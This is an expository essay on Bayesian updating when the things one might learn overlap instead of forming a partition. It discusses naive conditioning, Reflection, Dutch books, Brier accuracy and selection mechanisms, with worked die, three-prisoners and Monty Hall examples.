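# Conditioning on evidence that does not form a partition

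## Credences, conditionalization and partitions

Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for revising one's beliefs in response to evidence. When someone learns that something is true, she drops the possibilities it excludes and scales up her confidence in the others until the total is 1 again. The best-known defences of the rule concern inquiries in which the things one might learn exclude one another, as when a test comes back positive or negative, or a die lands odd or even. But the things one might learn often overlap. A friend who has seen the die might say that it shows at most 4 or that it shows at least 3, and both remarks would be true if it shows 3 or 4. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether the rule still holds in such cases and, if not, what should replace it.

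A *state space* is the set of ways the world might be, as far as the problem describes them; for one roll of a die it has six members. A *proposition* is the set of states in which it is true, so "the roll is even" is the set {2,4,6}. A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Most Bayesians hold that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states this norm as follows: no credence is negative, the credences in the individual states sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in its states. Someone who thinks the die is fair gives each face 1/6, and therefore gives 1/2 to "even" and 2/3 to "at most 4".

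The *conditional probability* of A given E is the share of E's probability that lies inside A:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not zero.

Conditionalization is the rule that when E is a person's total evidence, her new credence in any proposition A should equal her old conditional credence P(A | E).

Suppose the friend announces that the roll is even. The credences in 1, 3 and 5 drop to 0. The credences in 2, 4 and 6 were 1/6 each and summed to 1/2, so doubling them restores a total of 1, and each becomes 1/3. Credence that the number is prime, the set {2,3,5}, falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because 2 is the only prime still possible. The formula gives the same figure, (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

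Doubling keeps the surviving states in their old proportions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reason for wanting this. The evidence is true in all the surviving states, so it cannot distinguish between them, so it seems to favour them equally. The entry *Conditionalization* in the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology* starts from a different thought, that learning should reflect one's past suppositions. Before the announcement our listener already gave a six one chance in three on the supposition that the roll was even; afterwards the supposition has become a certainty, and nothing else has changed. (Evidence that makes nothing certain, such as a glimpse of cloth in dim light, calls for a different rule, due to Richard Jeffrey.)

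One's *total evidence* on an occasion is the strongest proposition one learns on that occasion. If the friend says "even" and then adds "and more than 3", the listener's total evidence is {4,6}, and each of those faces should get 1/2. If she instead conditioned her original credences on the second remark alone, she would give 1/3 to a five, which the first remark had excluded. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, describes two ways to avoid this mistake. One can update on each new piece of evidence, starting from the credences one has just before it arrives, or one can take any stretch of time and update once on everything learned in it. For plain conditionalization the two procedures agree, because conditioning on E and then on F gives the same result as conditioning on both together.

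### What one might have learned instead

So far the rule concerns a single proposition E. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, also gives a version for a list of propositions, one of which the person will learn is true. He suggests that the single-proposition rule is tacitly a case of this one, since someone who might learn E would presumably update on the negation of E if she learned that E was false. This is a natural presumption, but it depends on substantial assumptions about the inquiry.

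A *partition* is a family of sets such that every possible state belongs to exactly one of them. The sets are called its *cells*. For the six faces of a die, odd and even form a partition, and so do {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. A *covering* is a family of sets such that every possible state belongs to at least one of them, so the sets may overlap. "At most 4" and "at least 3" form a covering of the six faces, and both contain 3 and 4. Two states are in the same *atom* of a covering when they belong to exactly the same sets in the covering. Here the atoms are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. The atoms of a covering always form a partition, but the person may have no way to learn which atom she is in.

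Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* defines a *learning scenario* as the set of propositions that might turn out to be one's total evidence, where it is certain that exactly one of them will. If the friend is sure to announce odd or even, the scenario consists of those two sets. Silence can also be evidence. If the listener knows that he shouts on a six and otherwise keeps quiet, her scenario is {6} and {1,2,3,4,5}. But suppose he means to announce odd or even and sometimes forgets, with the same probability whatever the face. His silence then excludes nothing, so the scenario has three members: odd, even and the whole state space. These sets cover the state space without partitioning it, which Gallow's definition allows.

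Gallow adds that events describing the person's total evidence do form a partition. On any occasion, exactly one proposition is the strongest that the person learns, so exactly one of the events "my total evidence is odd", "my total evidence is even" and "my total evidence is the whole space" must occur. A proposition can be true without being the person's total evidence.

### Content and report

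The *content* of a piece of evidence is the set in which it places the actual state. The *report* is the event of receiving that evidence. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025), a patient may show no improvement, partial improvement or complete improvement. The content of the remark that the patient is responding to treatment is the set containing partial and complete improvement. One can understand this content without knowing who makes such remarks, on what occasions, or what they would have said otherwise. People who consult a medical study or an opaque algorithm often lack this knowledge, which is why Dominiak and colleagues build a theory of updating that separates the content from the mechanism that produces it.

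A report can carry more information than its content. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern ask whether observing a set is the same as discovering that the set contains the actual state. In general it is not. Suppose a friend says "even" when a die shows a six and says nothing on every other roll. The content of the word is still {2,4,6}, but he says it in only one state. A listener who knows his habit should be certain of a six, whereas conditioning on the content would give a six probability 1/3. The argument for keeping the probabilities of the surviving states in proportion has a gap here, because "even" is true of both 2 and 6, but this speaker's saying it rules out 2.

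With a partition the gap closes. Suppose that the friend always speaks truly, that he makes exactly one report whatever the roll, and that his possible reports correspond one to one with the cells of a partition. Take any state, say 4. Only one cell contains it, the even numbers. "Odd" would be false, so he must say "even". The same reasoning applies to each of the other faces, and it follows that he says "even" in the states 2, 4 and 6 and in no others. Report and content therefore pick out the same states, and

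P(A | the friend says "even") = P(A | the roll is even)

for every proposition A about the die. The listener need know nothing about the friend's habits or preferences, because the requirement to speak truly leaves him nothing to choose.

### The balance of present and future credence

Partitions have another convenient property. If E₁, …, Eₙ are the cells of a partition, then for any proposition A

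P(A) = P(E₁) P(A | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) P(A | Eₙ).

The proof uses the fact that exactly one cell contains the actual state. A therefore divides into the non-overlapping pieces "A and E₁", …, "A and Eₙ", and its probability is the sum of theirs. By the definition of conditional probability, each piece has probability P(Eᵢ) P(A | Eᵢ). A cell with probability zero adds nothing, so we can leave it out. The sum could count some states more than once if the cells overlapped, or miss some if the cells left a gap.

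A person's prior credence, held before a report, equals the average of the posterior credences she might hold after it, each weighted by the probability that she will come to hold it. Suppose she will be told whether a fair die landed odd or even. Her credence that the number is prime would be 2/3 after "odd" and 1/3 after "even", and half of 2/3 plus half of 1/3 is the prior, 1/2. An average lies within the range of the numbers averaged, so the posteriors cannot all be higher than the prior, or all lower, and if one possible report would make her more confident, another would make her less confident.

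*Reflection*, the general principle behind this balance, requires present credence to equal the expectation of one's future credence. The identity just proved implies Reflection for anyone who knows they will conditionalize on a partition. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, also defends a weaker form, which requires only that present opinion lie within the range of opinions one may come to have. In his example, a weather forecaster announces on the evening news that the chance of rain is 50 per cent. Something is wrong with his procedures, whether or not it rains, because every possible run of overnight data would lead him to lower that figure to below 20 per cent by morning.

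Philosophers disagree about how far Reflection holds. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, notes numerous apparent counterexamples, and Huttegger traces many of them to changes of belief that do not come from evidence, such as forgetting or manipulation. In one that van Fraassen discusses, a man is sure that he ate a croissant this morning but expects that in a year he will have forgotten and will think it unlikely. It would be odd for this to make him less sure today. Many writers therefore restrict the principle to cases in which one gains information. That restriction seems right, but it does not justify a rule that violates Reflection when the evidence is true and the person's memory is sound.

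Huttegger also proves a converse, extending a theorem of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. If a prior is a weighted average of finitely many possible posteriors, then some state space, perhaps richer than the one the person has in mind, contains a partition such that conditioning on its cells yields exactly those posteriors. The construction pairs each state with a label for each posterior, and gives the pair of state s and label i the probability Bᵢ × Pᵢ(s), where Pᵢ is the posterior and Bᵢ its weight in the average. Summing over the labels gives back the prior, and conditioning on label i gives Pᵢ. If no weights produce the prior, no such space exists. So if every posterior gives the same proposition a higher probability than the prior does, no redescription of the case, however fine, makes it learning from a partition.

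### Losing money and missing the truth

Arguments about updating often use bets. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. She will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false, so she pays $105 in total and is certain to get back only $100.

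As Gallow observes, a person can be certain to lose money on bets made at different times without having been irrational. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in a proposition and pays 60 cents for a one-dollar bet on it. She then receives evidence that lowers her credence to 0.4, and pays 60 cents for a one-dollar bet against it. She is now certain to lose 20 cents, but she might have received other evidence instead. A way of updating is discredited if a bookmaker who knows no more than she does could plan bets in advance that guarantee her a loss. Whether such a plan exists depends on what she might learn.

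The standard argument of this kind for conditionalization, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller first published, assumes that her learning scenario is a partition. Suppose that on hearing "even" she would raise her credence in a six to 1/2 instead of 1/3. Before the report, a bookmaker pays her $4 for a bet that returns $12 on a six, and she must refund the $4 if the roll is odd. She also bets him $1 at even money that the roll is even. If the friend says "even", the bookmaker sells her, for $6, a new bet that returns $12 on a six. Each trade is fair by her credences at the time.

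| Her gain or loss in dollars | Odd | 2 or 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet she sells beforehand | 0 | +4 | −8 |
| Side bet on even | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Bet she buys after "even" | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If she had moved to a figure below 1/3, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades. Gallow cites Brian Skyrms for the converse, that someone who conditionalizes on a partition is safe from such plans. The scheme depends on the partition in the column for odd rolls. When the friend does not say "even", the roll is not even, and the bet on a six is off. If he could say something else on an even roll, she might have the first bet without the second, and the sum would no longer be the same in every state.

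Those who think money is irrelevant to a dispute about belief appeal instead to accuracy, the closeness of credences to the truth. The *Brier score* measures inaccuracy by squared error. A credence x in a proposition scores (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false, so lower scores are better. The score of a set of credences is the sum of these scores over a chosen list of propositions, such as one for each face of the die. Huttegger notes that conditionalization is also the best policy for expected accuracy when the possible evidence forms a partition.

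But on a roll of 3 the friend could truthfully say either "at most 4" or "at least 3". What should a listener do when two of the things she might have learned can both be true?

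## How overlapping evidence upsets conditionalization

Suppose that the friend rolls a fair die where the listener cannot see it and then makes exactly one of two reports, "at most 4" (the roll is in {1,2,3,4}) or "at least 3" (the roll is in {3,4,5,6}). She knows that he will make one of these reports and that it will be true. On a 1 or a 2 he has to say "at most 4", and on a 5 or a 6 he has to say "at least 3". On a 3 or a 4 he can say either, and she has no idea how he chooses. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce *coarse evidence*, which shows only that the actual state lies in a certain set.

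If he says "at most 4", how confident should she be that the roll is a 3? Most people who have studied some probability would drop 5 and 6 and scale up the probabilities of the other four faces to 1/4 each. Van Ommen and colleagues call this *naive conditioning*. The listener conditions on the content of the report, in a state space that contains only the six faces and not the report itself. This raises her credence in {3,4} from 1/3 to 1/2.

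If he says "at least 3" instead, four faces again remain possible, each gets 1/4, and her credence in {3,4} again rises to 1/2. She can work this out before the roll, which leaves her in the odd position of giving {3,4} a credence of 1/3 while knowing that she will raise it to 1/2 whatever he says.

Nothing here depends on the die. Let e₁ and e₂ be two sets that together cover the state space, suppose that a person will learn exactly one of them, and write o for their overlap, "e₁ and e₂". Since o lies wholly inside each set, "o and eᵢ" is simply o, and therefore

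P(o | eᵢ) = P(o and eᵢ) / P(eᵢ) = P(o) / P(eᵢ).

Since the overlap o lies inside both sets, P(o | eᵢ) = P(o) / P(eᵢ). So if the overlap has a positive prior probability and neither set is certain beforehand, P(o | eᵢ) is greater than P(o) for both sets. In the die example, the probability of the overlap rises from 1/3 to (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

This violates Reflection however likely the listener thinks each of her friend's reports is. Her credence in {3,4} will be 1/2 after either report, so her expected future credence is 1/2, while her current credence is 1/3. This also violates the weaker principle that van Fraassen defends, since 1/3 lies outside the range of credences she may come to have. She also cannot be learning the cells of a finer partition that she has failed to describe, because no weighted average of these posteriors equals her prior.

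Even evidence selected to support one side may lower credence in that side's claim. In a comment below Williamson (2012), *Deconstructing Dynamic Dutch Books*, a reader named Corey discusses Jon Williamson's example of a juror who knows that the prosecution is too competent to present anything that would hurt its own case. Corey thinks her credence in the defendant's guilt can still fall. She already knows that the prosecutors thought the case worth bringing, so she expects them to have some evidence. If it is weaker than she expected, her credence should drop, although the same evidence might raise the credence of someone who had never heard of the case. This seems right, and it fits the distinction between content and report. The content of a weak piece of evidence may incriminate the defendant a little, but the fact that the prosecution offered nothing better counts in his favour.

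### A sure loss for the conditionalizer

A bookmaker can profit from a credence that he knows will rise. Before the friend speaks, he buys from the listener, for 1/3 of a dollar, a bet that pays $1 if the roll is 3 or 4. After the friend speaks, he sells her the same bet for 1/2 of a dollar. Each price is fair by her credence at the time. If the roll is 3 or 4, she pays $1 on the bet she sold and collects $1 on the bet she bought. On any other roll, neither bet pays. Either way, she loses 1/6 of a dollar, the difference between the two prices.

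Gallow credits the discovery of such strategies to Hild (1998), in *The coherence argument against conditionalization*. For two overlapping sets, the loss is always P(o | eᵢ) − P(o), which is positive by the proof above but can differ between the two reports. If the friend will say either "at most 5" or "at least 5", the overlap is {5}, which has a prior probability of 1/6. Naive conditioning raises this probability to 1/5 after "at most 5" and to 1/2 after "at least 5", so the listener loses 1/30 or 1/3 of a dollar, respectively.

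Williamson sees three responses to the claim that every rule except conditionalization leads to sure loss over time. One can accept conditionalization, give up on a universal formal rule, or doubt that this kind of loss matters. He takes the third and thinks he is in a minority. The die example makes the first response harder to accept, because there the person who conditions on the content of her evidence is the one who loses. Hild replaces the usual condition about bets with a principle about decisions, so the argument no longer needs the assumption that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values.

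Naive conditioning can also reduce expected accuracy, even when no money is at stake. If the listener conditions naively, her credence in {3,4} will certainly be 1/2, and its Brier score, where lower is better, will certainly be 1/4. If she ignores the friend and stays at 1/3, the score will be 4/9 with probability 1/3 and 1/9 with probability 2/3, an average of 2/9. So by her own prior credences, she should expect to be more accurate about {3,4} if she ignores the report. On other questions, such as whether the roll is a 6, the report improves even a naive listener's expected accuracy.

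In an abstract for a talk to the Jowett Society (2018), Das states two conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for an updating plan to be safe from planned losses. *Transparency* requires, roughly, that someone who follows the plan be certain exactly what evidence she has. *Reflectiveness* requires that she be unable to conduct an inquiry that she regards as guaranteed to raise her credence in some proposition. The naive listener does not meet *Reflectiveness*.

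### Where the argument for conditionalization needs a partition

The Teller-Lewis argument seemed to prove that only conditionalizers are safe from a sure loss. Suppose a person's credence in A on learning E would be lower than P(A | E). The bookmaker then uses the earlier scheme with the trades on A reversed. He sells her a bet on A, which he refunds if E is false, and a small side bet on E. If she learns E, he buys back the bet on A for less than she paid.

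The argument has a gap at the last trade, in which the bookmaker buys the bet back. He does this only if she *learns* E, but the calculation of her losses assumes he does it whenever E is *true*. That assumption holds with a partition, because if E is true, it is the only thing she could have learned. With overlapping sets, E can be true when she has learned something else, and then he never buys the bet back.

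We can test the scheme on a listener who keeps her credence in {3,4} at 1/3 whichever report she hears. Her prior credence in {3,4} conditional on "at most 4" is 1/2, so she departs from naive conditioning and should be open to attack. To avoid fractions, we set the payoff of bets on {3,4} at $12. She buys the conditional bet for $6 and, after hearing "at most 4", sells a bet on {3,4} for $4. She also buys a side bet for $2 that pays $3 if the roll is at most 4.

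| Her gain or loss in dollars | Roll 1 or 2, "at most 4" | Roll 3 or 4, "at most 4" | Roll 3 or 4, "at least 3" | Roll 5 or 6, "at least 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on {3,4} | −6 | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Side bet on {1,2,3,4} | +1 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Bet she sells after "at most 4" | +4 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | +7 | −2 |

The bookmaker's plan fails in the case shown in the third column of figures. The roll is at most 4, so the conditional bet stands and she wins it. But the friend has said "at least 3", so the bookmaker has not made the trade that was meant to take her winnings away. This case cannot arise when the possible reports form a partition, because then only one of them is true.

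Pratt-Hartmann, in *Conditionalization and Total Knowledge*, describes the hidden assumption slightly differently. The bookmaker has to know what the person's credences will be if E is true, so the truth of E must settle what she has come to know. Pratt-Hartmann's example is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another that does not hide the prize. If the prize is behind the contestant's door, the other two doors both hide nothing, and the host may open either. The proposition that a particular one of them hides nothing therefore does not settle what the contestant has learned. Pratt-Hartmann concludes that the argument instead supports conditioning on the proposition that she *has learned* that the door hides nothing, which does settle it.

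The argument shows only that a person should conditionalize when the things she might learn form a partition. Its users often want the stronger conclusion that she should always conditionalize on what she learns, but that requires the further premise that an ideally rational person's possible evidence always forms a partition. Zendejas Medina (2023) notes in *Just as Planned* that Lewis's argument, taken at full strength, surprisingly seems to imply that nobody can rationally be uncertain what her evidence is.

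### Does the bookmaker know too much?

A sure loss doesn't show that a bettor is irrational if the bookmaker has inside information, and Gallow considers an objection to the reverse strategy on these grounds. The listener's total evidence is supposed to be either {1,2,3,4} or {3,4,5,6}, and neither proposition is about what her evidence is. If she were sure to find out which one was her total evidence, she would learn something stronger, and her possible evidence would form a partition. For the bets to be fair, the bookmaker must not find this out either, so it is unclear how he can know which bet to offer her afterwards.

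Gallow replies that the bookmaker is disposed to offer a certain bet when certain evidence arrives, as the conditionalizer is disposed to adopt certain credences when it arrives. Neither has to know that the evidence has arrived, just as a person can be disposed to get a headache after eating monosodium glutamate (a flavouring) without being able to tell whether she has eaten any.

The comparison between making an offer and getting a headache is a little strained, but the bookmaker's strategy doesn't depend on it. In the die example the second bet costs 1/2 after either report, so he can arrange both trades before the roll. Where the two prices differ, he can always charge the lower one. With "at most 5" and "at least 5", he offers the bet on {5} for 1/5, which the listener will consider fair after the first report and cheap after the second. She then loses 1/30 of a dollar for certain, and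 he has used no information about what she heard.

A more serious doubt is whether the bets count against conditionalization at all. In the story as told, the listener hears the friend speak, so she learns that he made this report as well as that its content is true. Conditioning on her total evidence would then mean conditioning on the fact that he made the report, which can give a different answer from conditioning on its content alone. For example, if he flips a fair coin to choose his report when the roll is a 3 or a 4, her credence in {3,4} should stay at 1/3. On this description, the bets count only against naive conditioning. They count against conditionalization only if a person's total evidence can be exactly {1,2,3,4} when it might have been {3,4,5,6}.

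### Hild's regress

Could the listener keep naive conditioning and restore Reflection by changing her prior? Gallow reports Hild's argument that conditionalization and Reflection are inconsistent in such cases, and illustrates the conflict with numbers that fit the die exactly.

She begins with credence 1/3 in each of {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Her credence in {3,4} will be 1/2 whatever she hears, so she follows Reflection and raises it to 1/2 now, which leaves 1/4 for each of the other pairs. But she still plans to condition on the content of the report, and from her new credences either report would raise {3,4} to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. She moves to 2/3, leaving 1/6 for each of the other pairs, but now either report would take her to (2/3) / (5/6) = 4/5, and in the next round to 8/9. Each round doubles her odds on {3,4}, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, 4:1 and so on, so her credence that a fair die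 has landed on 3 or 4 approaches 1 before her friend has reported anything.

The process stops only when she is certain that the roll is 3 or 4, or certain that it is not. Either certainty would satisfy both principles and protect her from the bookmaker but, as Gallow remarks, neither could be rational. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow makes the related argument that if a person conditionalizes on evidence that can leave open what her evidence is, she could raise her confidence in a proposition as high as she likes, whether or not it is true.

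Changing the friend's vocabulary suggests that the prior should stay where it is. Suppose that instead of the usual reports he will say either "not a 3" or "not a 4". These also overlap, in {1,2,5,6}, and naive conditioning on either would lower the listener's credence in {3,4} from 1/3 to 1/5. If she should defer to credences she foresees in this way, she would have to become more or less confident in {3,4} before hearing anything, depending on which pair of phrases her friend had chosen.

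Mahtani (2017), in *Basic-Know And Super-Know*, has a similar example. Four people hold one ticket each in a lottery, and the organizer draws two winning tickets at random. You hold ticket 1, and your credence that it won is 1/2. If you learned only that ticket 2 had won, your credence would fall to 1/3, and the same holds for tickets 3 and 4. At least one of those three must have won, so you know that there is some truth that would lower your credence to 1/3 if you learned it. But at least one of the three must also have lost, and learning only that a particular one had lost would raise your credence to 2/3. If knowing that such a truth exists were reason enough to change your credence now, you would have to change it to both 1/3 and 2/3, which is impossible.

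Mahtani explains the mistake by distinguishing two senses of "know". A person may know that knowledge is the greatest gift without knowing that this is a certain guru's second tenet. In one sense she knows the second tenet, but in another she does not, because she could not say which proposition it is. Mahtani holds that you should defer to the credence you would have after learning a truth if you would also find out which proposition it is, but not if you would merely come to know the proposition. The naive listener arrives at 1/2 from the content of the report alone, without considering that her friend chose to report that content, so the 1/2 gives her no reason to revise her prior.

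### What escapes the loss

One might suspect that overlapping evidence leaves everyone exposed, whatever rule they follow. In fact Gallow shows that infinitely many strategies are safe in the two-report case. For the die, pick any number x from 0 to 1/3. The listener is safe if her credence in {3,4} becomes

x / (1/3 + x) after "at most 4", and (1/3 − x) / (2/3 − x) after "at least 3".

The formula comes from splitting the overlap's probability of 1/3 between the two reports, with x going to "at most 4" and 1/3 − x to "at least 3". After this split the reports behave like the cells of a partition, so conditioning on them is safe. With x = 1/6, her probability stays at 1/3 whichever report she gets. With x = 1/12, it falls to 1/5 after "at most 4" and rises to 3/7 after "at least 3". At either end of the range, it drops to 0 after one report and rises to 1/2 after the other, and no value of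 x makes it 1/2 whichever report she gets.

Safety from the bookmaker therefore rules out the naive answer but allows more than one alternative. It even allows some surprising changes in credence. Half the faces in {1,2,3,4} are odd, and so are half of those in {3,4,5,6}, so neither content bears on whether the roll is odd. Yet a listener who raises their credence in "odd" to 2/3 after "at most 4" and lowers it to 1/3 after "at least 3" is safe, because these would be the right credences if the friend always said "at most 4" on a 3 and "at least 3" on a 4.

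Only some overlapping families let a bookmaker plan a loss for the conditionalizer, and Gallow gives a condition under which a family does. The condition concerns groups of possible reports that can all be true together and that, when all true, make every report outside the group false. Suppose someone knows only that at least one report in such a group is true and that every report outside it is false. The group has *breathing room* if that person would be unsure whether all the reports in the group are true. When some group has breathing room, a bookmaker can arrange bets on which the conditionalizer may lose and cannot win.

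For example, let the possible reports be {1,2}, {2,3} and {4,5,6}. Someone who knew only that the roll was at most 3 would give a 2 probability 1/3, but a listener who conditions on {1,2} or {2,3} gives it probability 1/2. The bookmaker buys a $1 bet on a 2 from her for 1/3 of a dollar and sells it back for 1/2 of a dollar after either of those reports. Both trades are cancelled if the roll is above 3, so she loses 1/6 of a dollar on low rolls and nothing on high ones. He then adds an even-money bet of 1/12 of a dollar, which she wins if the roll is at most 3. With this bet included, she loses 1/12 of a dollar on every roll.

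The friend who sometimes forgets to announce "odd" or "even" is a different case. The content of his silence is the whole state space, which overlaps with both announcements. If we group the silence with "odd", both contents in the group are true in every state where "even" is false, so there is no breathing room. The same holds if we group the silence with "even". If he is equally likely to forget whatever the roll, the listener can condition on the content each time without any risk from the bookmaker, because her credence in "odd" goes to 1 or 0 or stays at 1/2, and the average is 1/2.

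## Conditioning on having received the evidence

Bayesians usually reply to these examples that the listener should condition on the event that her friend made the report. To do this, she needs a state space that describes his remarks as well as the die.

We build the larger space by pairing each face with each report that the friend could truthfully make about it. The faces 1, 2, 5 and 6 appear in one pair each, and 3 and 4 appear in two, which makes eight pairs. The contents of the reports overlap, but he makes exactly one report, so the events "he says 'at most 4'" and "he says 'at least 3'" form a partition of the eight pairs. As with any partition, conditioning on these events therefore satisfies Reflection, and a bookmaker cannot exploit someone who does it.

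The listener also needs probabilities for the pairs. A *selection mechanism* gives, for each state, the probability of each report that is true in it. The probability of a pair is the prior probability of the state times the probability of the report in that state, so after a report r her credence in a state s should be

P(s | r) = P(s) P(r | s) / P(r),

where P(r) is the sum of P(s) P(r | s) over all the states.

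Suppose the friend flips a fair coin to decide what to say on a 3 or a 4. This gives the following probabilities.

| | Roll 1 or 2 | Roll 3 or 4 | Roll 5 or 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He says "at most 4" | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| He says "at least 3" | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If he says "at most 4", she keeps the first row and doubles its entries. Faces 1 and 2 get 1/3 each, and faces 3 and 4 get 1/6 each, so her credence in {3,4} stays at 1/3. A 3 is now half as likely as a 1, because he always says "at most 4" on a 1 but only half the time on a 3. Van Ommen and colleagues check this by counting: in 6,000 rolls, they expect about 3,000 reports of "at most 4", and about 500 of those, or one in six, follow a 3.

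The friend's coin corresponds to x = 1/6 in the strategies that Gallow found safe from the bookmaker.

Conditioning on the report is also more accurate. These are the expected Brier scores, where lower is better, for a friend who flips the coin.

| | Over the six faces | On {3,4} alone |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the report | 0.722 | 0.222 |
| Condition on the content | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Ignore the report | 0.833 | 0.222 |

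The naive listener gets three quarters of the available improvement on the question of which face came up, because she is right to drop two of the faces. She always scores 0.75 over the six faces, where lower is better. Conditioning on the report does worse than this if the die shows a 3 or a 4, scoring 0.944, but it scores 0.611 on the other four faces, which together come up twice as often.

### Protocols

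Puzzles of this kind date from the nineteenth century, and statisticians have explained them in many ways. In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) revisits his 1985 argument that one may condition on B only if a *protocol* lists B as something one might learn. A protocol specifies what one might learn at each stage, depending on what has happened so far. For a single report, a protocol with probabilities attached is a selection mechanism.

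Shafer illustrates the idea with a series of yes-or-no observations. Three coin tosses have 8 possible sequences and therefore 256 events. But at any moment, someone watching the tosses has learned one of only 15 things: nothing (1 possibility), the first result (2), the first two results (4), or all three (8). The event "exactly two tosses landed heads" has a probability, but she never learns only that, so she never has to condition on it. Someone who missed the tosses might learn only that from a friend, but he is following a different protocol and needs to know what else the friend might have said.

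Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, also traced the problem to the choice of space. Grünwald and Halpern credit them and Shafer with this diagnosis, and contrast the "naive" space of states with a "sophisticated" space of *runs*. A run pairs a state with the series of observations the person makes, so the method also works for more than one report.

Suppose the listener asks her friend the same question twice about the same roll, and that on a 3 or a 4 he flips the coin afresh each time. He says "at most 4" both times. A naive listener would stay at 1/2 for {3,4}, because the second remark has the same content as the first. But the friend was certain to give this answer twice on a 1 or a 2, and had only a 1/4 chance of doing so on a 3 or a 4. So the listener's credence in {3,4} should fall from 1/3 to (1/12) / (1/3 + 1/12) = 1/5. If he had changed his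 answer, she would have been certain of {3,4}.

### Three prisoners and three doors

In the three-prisoners puzzle, two of the prisoners a, b and c will die and the third will live. Each has a 1/3 chance of living. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. He argues that the answer cannot give him any information about his own chances, since at least one of b and c is certain to die. The jailer, who tells the truth and will not reveal a's fate, says that b will die. Naively conditioning on b's death leaves a and c as the possible survivors and raises a's chance of survival to 1/2. The same would happen if the jailer named c, so a could apparently improve his chances just by asking.

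Let q be the probability that the jailer names b when a is the survivor and he is free to name either of the others. If c is the survivor, he has to name b. If b is the survivor, he has to name c. He therefore names b with probability 1/3 + q/3, and

P(a lives | the jailer names b) = (q/3) / (1/3 + q/3) = q / (1 + q).

At q = 1/2 this is 1/3, so a has learned nothing about his own fate, while c's chance has risen to 2/3. But a's claim that the answer could tell him nothing depends on how the jailer chooses, and it holds only at q = 1/2. If the jailer names b whenever he can (q = 1), hearing "b" raises a's chance to 1/2, and if a hears "c" he knows that he will die. If the jailer avoids naming b whenever he can (q = 0), a knows that he will die if he hears "b".

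Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, works through a version in which one man will die and the guard names one who will go free. He points out that the prisoner knows more than the fact that the guard gave this name. The prisoner also knows that he persuaded the guard to answer and that the guard was under a rule against revealing the prisoner's own fate. Shafer simplifies by assuming that the guard was certain to give in, and this assumption also matters.

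Suppose that the jailer in the first version always answers if a will live, but answers only half the time if a will die, because he finds the conversation painful. When he can choose between two names, he flips a fair coin. The probability that a lives and the jailer names b is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the probability that c lives and the jailer names b is also 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. So when a hears "b", his chance of survival is 1/2, the naive answer. His chance rises from 1/3 because the jailer is more likely to answer if a will live. If the jailer refuses, a learns that he will certainly die, which offsets the rise on average.

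The Monty Hall problem has the same structure as the prisoners problem. The contestant's door corresponds to prisoner a, the car to survival, and the door the host opens to the prisoner the jailer names. Suppose the contestant picks door 1, and let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. If the host opens door 3, the car is behind door 1 with probability q / (1 + q) and behind door 2 with probability 1 / (1 + q). If the host has no preference between doors, q is 1/2 and these probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3.

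A contestant who doesn't know q can still decide to switch, because switching wins with probability 1 / (1 + q) after the host's report, which is never less than 1/2. A contestant who always switches wins with overall probability 2/3 whatever the host's habits, because switching wins exactly when the first choice was wrong. But the probability that the car is behind a particular door, given a particular report, depends on q.

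The die example has the same structure as the game show. The pair {3,4} corresponds to the contestant's door, because neither report can rule it out, and {1,2} and {5,6} correspond to the other two doors. If the friend says "at most 4" with probability q when the roll is a 3 or a 4, the listener's credence in {3,4} after that report should be q / (1 + q). A person who switches doors in the game show but conditions naively on the die treats the same kind of evidence inconsistently.

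### When no report arrives

A person who conditions on reports must sometimes condition on their absence. Suppose a man at work thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a parcel has reached his house by noon. His neighbour has promised to send him a message if it comes, and she never sends one otherwise. She is a little forgetful, so the probability that she sends the message when the parcel comes is 0.8. At noon he has heard nothing.

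Let E be the proposition that the parcel has come. The probability of E together with silence is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability of silence without E is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Therefore

P(E | silence) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6.

Silence is possible whether or not the parcel has come, so it has no content that excludes anything, and naive conditioning would leave his credence in E at 1/2. A message would have made him certain of E, so his credence could rise but never fall. He expects a message with probability 0.4, so his expected future credence would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.7, which violates Reflection. If silence instead lowers his credence to 1/6, his expected future credence is 0.5, equal to his current credence.

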